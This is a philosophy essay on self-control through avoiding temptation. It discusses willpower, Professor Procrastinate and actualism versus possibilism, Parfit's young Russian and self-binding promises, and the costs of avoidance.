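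The shopper on her detour isn't temperate, because she would want the toffees if she saw them. She isn't being continent either, because she has no craving to resist at the moment. But she is easy to mistake for a temperate person. In the Würzburg study, people who scored high on self-control reported less conflict between their desires and their goals. Temperate people would report this, but so would people who had arranged their lives to keep temptation away.

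Aristotle saw some sense in avoiding temptation. He thought that people judge pleasure badly, and advised them to treat it as the old men of Troy treated Helen when they admired her beauty but wanted to send her home.

### How can anyone resist what she most wants?

Resisting a temptation seems like the clearest case of self-control, but philosophers have found it hard to explain. *How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada, 2012) starts from a principle much like Davidson's first: if a person most wants to do something and thinks she is free to do it, she will do it if she does anything intentionally. Suppose Sally is on a diet and a waiter brings out a key lime pie. If she most wants to eat the pie, she will eat it, and she won't try to stop herself, because stopping isn't what she most wants. If she most wants to keep to her diet, she will do so without needing willpower.

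*Frog and Toad Lose Control* (Smith and Kennett, 2009) discusses the puzzle through a children's story in which two friends keep eating cookies after agreeing that they should stop. Smith and Kennett argue that when people control themselves at the moment of temptation, it is because a helpful thought comes to them, never because of something they do at that moment. Frog might find himself picturing the cookies as lumps of fat curdling in his stomach, and then no longer want another. He doesn't summon the thought, though he may have trained himself earlier to have thoughts like it.

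This surely happens sometimes. But people also tell themselves to push an urge away, and Sripada points out that this would be odd if they could only wait for the right thought to arrive. Mele (1998) defends the view that resisting can be an action. In one example, Ian thinks he should be painting the shed, but he is watching golf on television and wants to keep watching more than he wants to paint. He can still order himself to get up, because he can do that while he watches, so his desire to give the order doesn't compete with his desire to watch. The order changes what he most wants, and he turns off the television.

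Sripada thinks people can resist in a stronger way than this. In his example, Mike has been terrified of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. He is sitting on his boss's sofa when her Labrador comes in and paws at his legs. For several minutes he wants more than anything to run, but he never starts to get up. Mele would have to say that Mike began to flee and then stopped himself, or that his desire to flee weakened. Sripada explains the case by dividing the mind into a deliberative system, which weighs reasons, and an emotional system, which produces fears and cravings. On his view, only motives in the deliberative system count for or against using willpower. Mike's fear therefore can't outweigh his decision to use willpower, though it could still make the attempt fail.

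One could object that if Mike stays on the sofa, staying must be what he most wanted. Sripada needs "strongest desire" to mean something other than the desire Mike acts on. It could mean the one he would have acted on if he had made no effort. That definition removes the contradiction but leaves open what motivates the effort, which the two systems would explain.

The puzzle doesn't arise for self-control exercised in advance. When the shopper plans her route at home, she most wants to avoid sugar, so she acts on her strongest desire by choosing the long way. The desire she is trying to defeat would come later. Planning ahead can also prevent some of the failures that Sripada describes. Jill resists salty snacks every afternoon until a day when she has missed breakfast and lunch, and then she eats a large bag of crisps. She could have avoided this by eating lunch. Mack, who is as frightened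 of dogs as Mike, runs away from a Labrador in the street before it occurs to him to do anything else, so he never has a chance to use willpower.

### Is avoidance only a substitute?

Sripada (2020) describes a paradigm case of self-control in which a person resists looking at his phone during a very boring lecture. A student who left his phone at home would hear the same lecture, but many people would give him less credit.

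Rutgers' *New Insights on the Significance of Willpower to Self-Control* describes experiments in which Zachary Irving, Jordan Bridges and colleagues asked people to read short stories about characters facing temptation. The researchers separated what the character did beforehand from whether she used willpower at the time. Readers credited her with self-control only when she used willpower, even in a story based on Ulysses. When a character planned ahead, readers' judgments depended on whether she needed willpower to start the plan and to carry it through.

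Bermúdez and Murray's participants were more tolerant. They accepted several kinds of strategy as genuine self-control, but thought purely mental strategies were more typical than ones that relied on a person's surroundings. When asked to suggest solutions, they also suggested many more mental strategies and rated them as more effective. The two findings may be compatible, because people who hear that someone stayed away from the pub may assume this was hard and give the person credit for that.

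These experiments show how people use the word, and people might have a good reason to use it this way. We often judge an ability by what someone can do without help. Writing every appointment in a diary doesn't give a man a good memory, and if he loses the diary he will miss his meetings. Similarly, the shopper bought the toffees the week the pallets blocked her usual route.

But the man is still good at keeping appointments, which is usually what matters. *The Science of Self-Control* (Amaya, 2020) defines self-control as the ability to align one's behaviour with one's goals and standards when facing certain motivational conflicts, and allows that people may sometimes do this by circumventing the conflict. The detour is also the shopper's own work. If the shop stopped selling toffees, she would eat just as few of them, but she would deserve no credit. Instead, she noticed what she tends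 to do, decided she doesn't want to do it, and arranged her trip accordingly, so it would be strange to say she isn't controlling herself.

Her detour does leave us knowing very little about how well she can resist temptation, which we sometimes need to know. For example, someone who has stayed sober by never going near alcohol should think carefully before taking a job as a bartender.

### The squash player's adviser

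The shopper takes the long route because she expects that she would give in on the short one. Perhaps she should instead do what a more rational person would do in her place.

Michael Smith argues against this using a variation on Watson's squash player, who has lost badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. On the *example model*, the player has reason to do what he would want to do if he were fully rational, which is to go over and shake hands. But the actual player is so angry that if he went over, he couldn't stop himself from hitting his opponent. On the *advice model*, which Smith prefers, the player has reason to do what his fully rational self would want *him* to do given how angry he is, which is to walk off the court and calm down.

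Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, also favours the advice model. The example model has trouble with reasons that people have only because they are imperfect. For instance, a person may have reason to find something out, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know it. Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms, and that if reasons must be able to motivate us, it is a mistake to explain them by what someone would advise. Even if Johnson is right about what reasons are, the squash player would be unwise to copy a calm person before he has calmed down.

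An adviser still has to decide which of a person's faults to take as given. Tubert thinks the adviser should take as given what the person is capable of, along with any desires that don't depend on his other desires. If he wants to drink from a glass only because he wants gin and wrongly believes that the petrol in it is gin, the adviser can ignore his desire to drink from it. The shopper's craving doesn't depend on such a mistake, so her adviser would take it as given and send her the long way round. But Tubert also thinks that a strong craving for pickles may give someone a reason to eat some. If the same is true of toffee, a good adviser might sometimes tell the shopper to buy a small bag.

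### Professor Procrastinate

The squash player is an easy case because he *couldn't* stop himself. Cases where someone could behave well but won't are harder.

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave their own version in 1986. A graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student will get no job at all. The professor is able to write the comments, but if she agrees to, she won't.

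As with the wedding guest, actualists say she ought to decline. Possibilists say she ought to agree, because the best thing she can do is agree and then write the comments.

Possibilism looks worst when a lot is at stake. Suppose the student would kill himself if he got no job. Possibilists still have to say that the professor ought to agree, even though this would lead to his death. They can add that she also has a conditional obligation to decline if she won't write the comments. This is better guidance, but it is the same guidance actualists give.

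Possibilists also say that we shouldn't always advise people to do what they ought to do. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, although he ought to turn right. That seems correct, but it is of little use to someone advising herself, like the professor, who can't plan her week around advice she believes is false.

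Actualism has the opposite fault, because it lets people escape an obligation by being disposed to ignore it. The professor no longer has to help the student, because she would put it off. Actualism has a far worse implication for a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he is able to kill nobody on either day. It implies that he should kill one person today. If he cited his disposition to kill as an excuse, we would want him to change that disposition.

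Jackson and Pargetter try to keep both verdicts. They say the professor ought to agree and write the comments if we consider everything she could do over the whole period, but ought to decline if we consider only how she should answer the student now. She can't follow both verdicts, and they have to give up the attractive principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

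Other philosophers, including Douglas Portmore, hold that what a person ought to do depends on what she can make sure of *now*, a view called *securitism*. The professor ought to agree if firmly intending to write the comments when she agrees would lead her to write them. If she would fail whatever she intended now, she ought to decline. The view fits the shopper well, since she needs the detour if she would buy the toffees whatever she decided at home, but not if a firm decision there would get her past them. Critics object that securitism can excuse vicious people and require terrible acts when nothing a person intends now would secure anything better.

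In practice the professor, like the shopper, can only guess what she will do. Suppose the first-rate job is worth 10, the second-rate job 6 and no job 0. If there is a 30% chance that she will write the comments, agreeing is worth 3 on average, so she should decline. But if she can plan around her fault and raise the chance to 90%, perhaps by asking a colleague to sit with her on Thursday until she finishes, agreeing is worth 9. An actualist could then join the possibilist in telling her to agree.

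It can also mean working on the fault. In another example, Andy will give his spare money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people should give much more. He would rather play video games, and if he does, he will spend the money on more games. Actualists say he should read, because he won't give otherwise. Possibilists have to permit the games, because he *could* play them and still give tomorrow.

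### The young Russian and his wife

Securitists treat the parts of a person's future that she can't now secure much like other people's actions. Derek Parfit (1973) took a similar comparison further with a story he retold in *Reasons and Persons*.

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent. Is she free to do so?

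Parfit (1984) compares this with someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse him later because addiction clouds his judgement, and Ulysses can be refused at the mast because his judgement is clouded too. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, and most people believe that someone in his right mind can release another person from any promise made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should follow the later order.

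If the wife is still bound by her promise, it must be because the man asking for release isn't, in the relevant sense, the man she made it to. Parfit thinks this makes sense because what matters in a person's survival is a set of psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits. These links weaken over the decades, and after a great change we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the young socialist she loved. He no longer exists to release her, so she may feel bound as she would by a promise to someone who has died.

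Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that treating the later self as a different person undermines the young man's plan. Parfit accepts that a person may be unable to bind his later selves by a promise, any more than he can bind other people. But if the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man has tried to give away someone else's inheritance. The wife has probably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may have lapsed. And if her husband's change of heart is like a death, she is his widow, and the document gives a widow no power to revoke it.

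The last point is partly a joke, but the first is serious. Parfit could reply that the land passes under a legal document, not under a promise by the young man. But he would still have to explain why the young man was entitled to sign it.

Parfit's comparison also supports some kinds of binding. He says future selves, like future generations, "have no vote", so we need to protect their interests. He thinks a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, wrongs his later self much as he would wrong another person. If the boy gave his cigarette money to his sister, he would be protecting his later self, whereas the Russian would be taking something from his later self for the sake of the peasants. The shopper's detour is closer to the boy's case, because on most evenings she is glad she took it.

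This problem arises in practice for people with bipolar disorder. Some want to sign a *self-binding directive*, which asks doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time. Their case is more like Parfit's smoker than his Russian, because mania can distort a person's judgement. The directive is also easier to justify because they know from earlier episodes what they will later wish had happened.

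### What if the later self knows better?

In the 1973 version, the Russian asks his wife to regard her future husband "only as his later self". In the 1984 version, he says "corrupted later self", which makes his request more persuasive by assuming that he will change for the worse.

Suppose instead that by middle age he has learned from watching a neighbour give away an estate, only for moneylenders to take the land from the peasants within five years. He now wants to put his own estate into a trust that the peasants control but can't sell. His younger self would probably have agreed if he had known what happened to the neighbour's land, so his wife can consent without betraying him. She can ask whether his younger self would have accepted his reason for changing the plan, as he would not have if her husband had merely grown fond of the income.

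That test fails if the younger self was wrong. Imagine a young landowner who believes that peasants are unfit to own land. He fears that age will make him sentimental, so he makes his wife promise never to let him give them any. Later he gets to know the peasants and becomes ashamed of his old views. His younger self would have rejected every reason he now has for giving them land, yet his wife should surely help him do it. Huckleberry Finn would have been in a similar position if he had sworn in advance to hand Jim over.

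Both landowners endorsed their values on reflection, and both foresaw that they might change. If the wife is bound in the first case only because her husband became a new self, she is equally bound in the second. So she can't use the idea of successive selves to decide which self to side with. She has to judge whose values are better, or at least which of the two men was in a better position to know.

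A person binding herself can't settle that in advance, but she can allow for being wrong. The shopper risks a few minutes a week and can change her route whenever she likes. A man who signs away everything he will own, before he has managed an estate, has no way to correct a mistake. It seems reasonable to require more confidence in a value before making an arrangement that is hard to undo. If the danger is a passing craving, a delay is often enough. A rule that takes a week to cancel would outlast almost any craving for toffee, but it would delay an honest change of mind by only a week.

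### What avoidance costs

Most people who avoid temptation also give up something good, like Ulysses' crew, who were as safe from the Sirens as he was but didn't get to hear them sing. A drinker who stays away from parties misses her friends' birthdays, and a student who blocks the internet can't look up a word. These losses are easy to overlook because people who stay away don't see what they are missing.

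People can also keep avoiding a temptation after they no longer need to. Someone who never goes down the aisle doesn't find out whether she still needs to avoid it. She may keep taking the long route out of habit after her craving has faded, or after her doctor has told her that the sugar was never a problem. A larger rule can restrict someone's life in the same way. A man who gave up card games at twenty-five because he gambled might refuse to play snap with his granddaughter at sixty.

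A third drawback of avoidance is that the impulse may never change. If Mike avoids houses with dogs because he is afraid, he will feel better each time, but he won't learn that most dogs leave him alone. In exposure therapy, he might start with photographs of dogs and work up to sitting beside a calm Labrador until his fear subsided. This treatment works well for many phobias.

Standing in front of the toffees would probably do less to reduce the shopper's craving than being around a friendly dog would do to reduce Mike's fear. Therapists have tried this kind of exposure with addictions, by showing people a syringe or a drink while preventing them from using the drug, and the results have been less encouraging than for phobias. One likely reason is that people who stop responding to a cue in a clinic often respond again when they meet it somewhere else. Another is that a friendly dog shows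 Mike he was wrong to expect harm, while the shopper is right to expect that the toffees will taste good.

Aristotle drew a similar line. He thought people become temperate by abstaining from pleasures, but brave by getting used to facing frightening things. The contrast between phobias and addictions suggests this is still fair advice. The shopper could try the short route once a year or so to see whether she still needs the detour, since at worst she would buy one bag of toffees. A former heroin user has much less reason to test himself or herself in this way.
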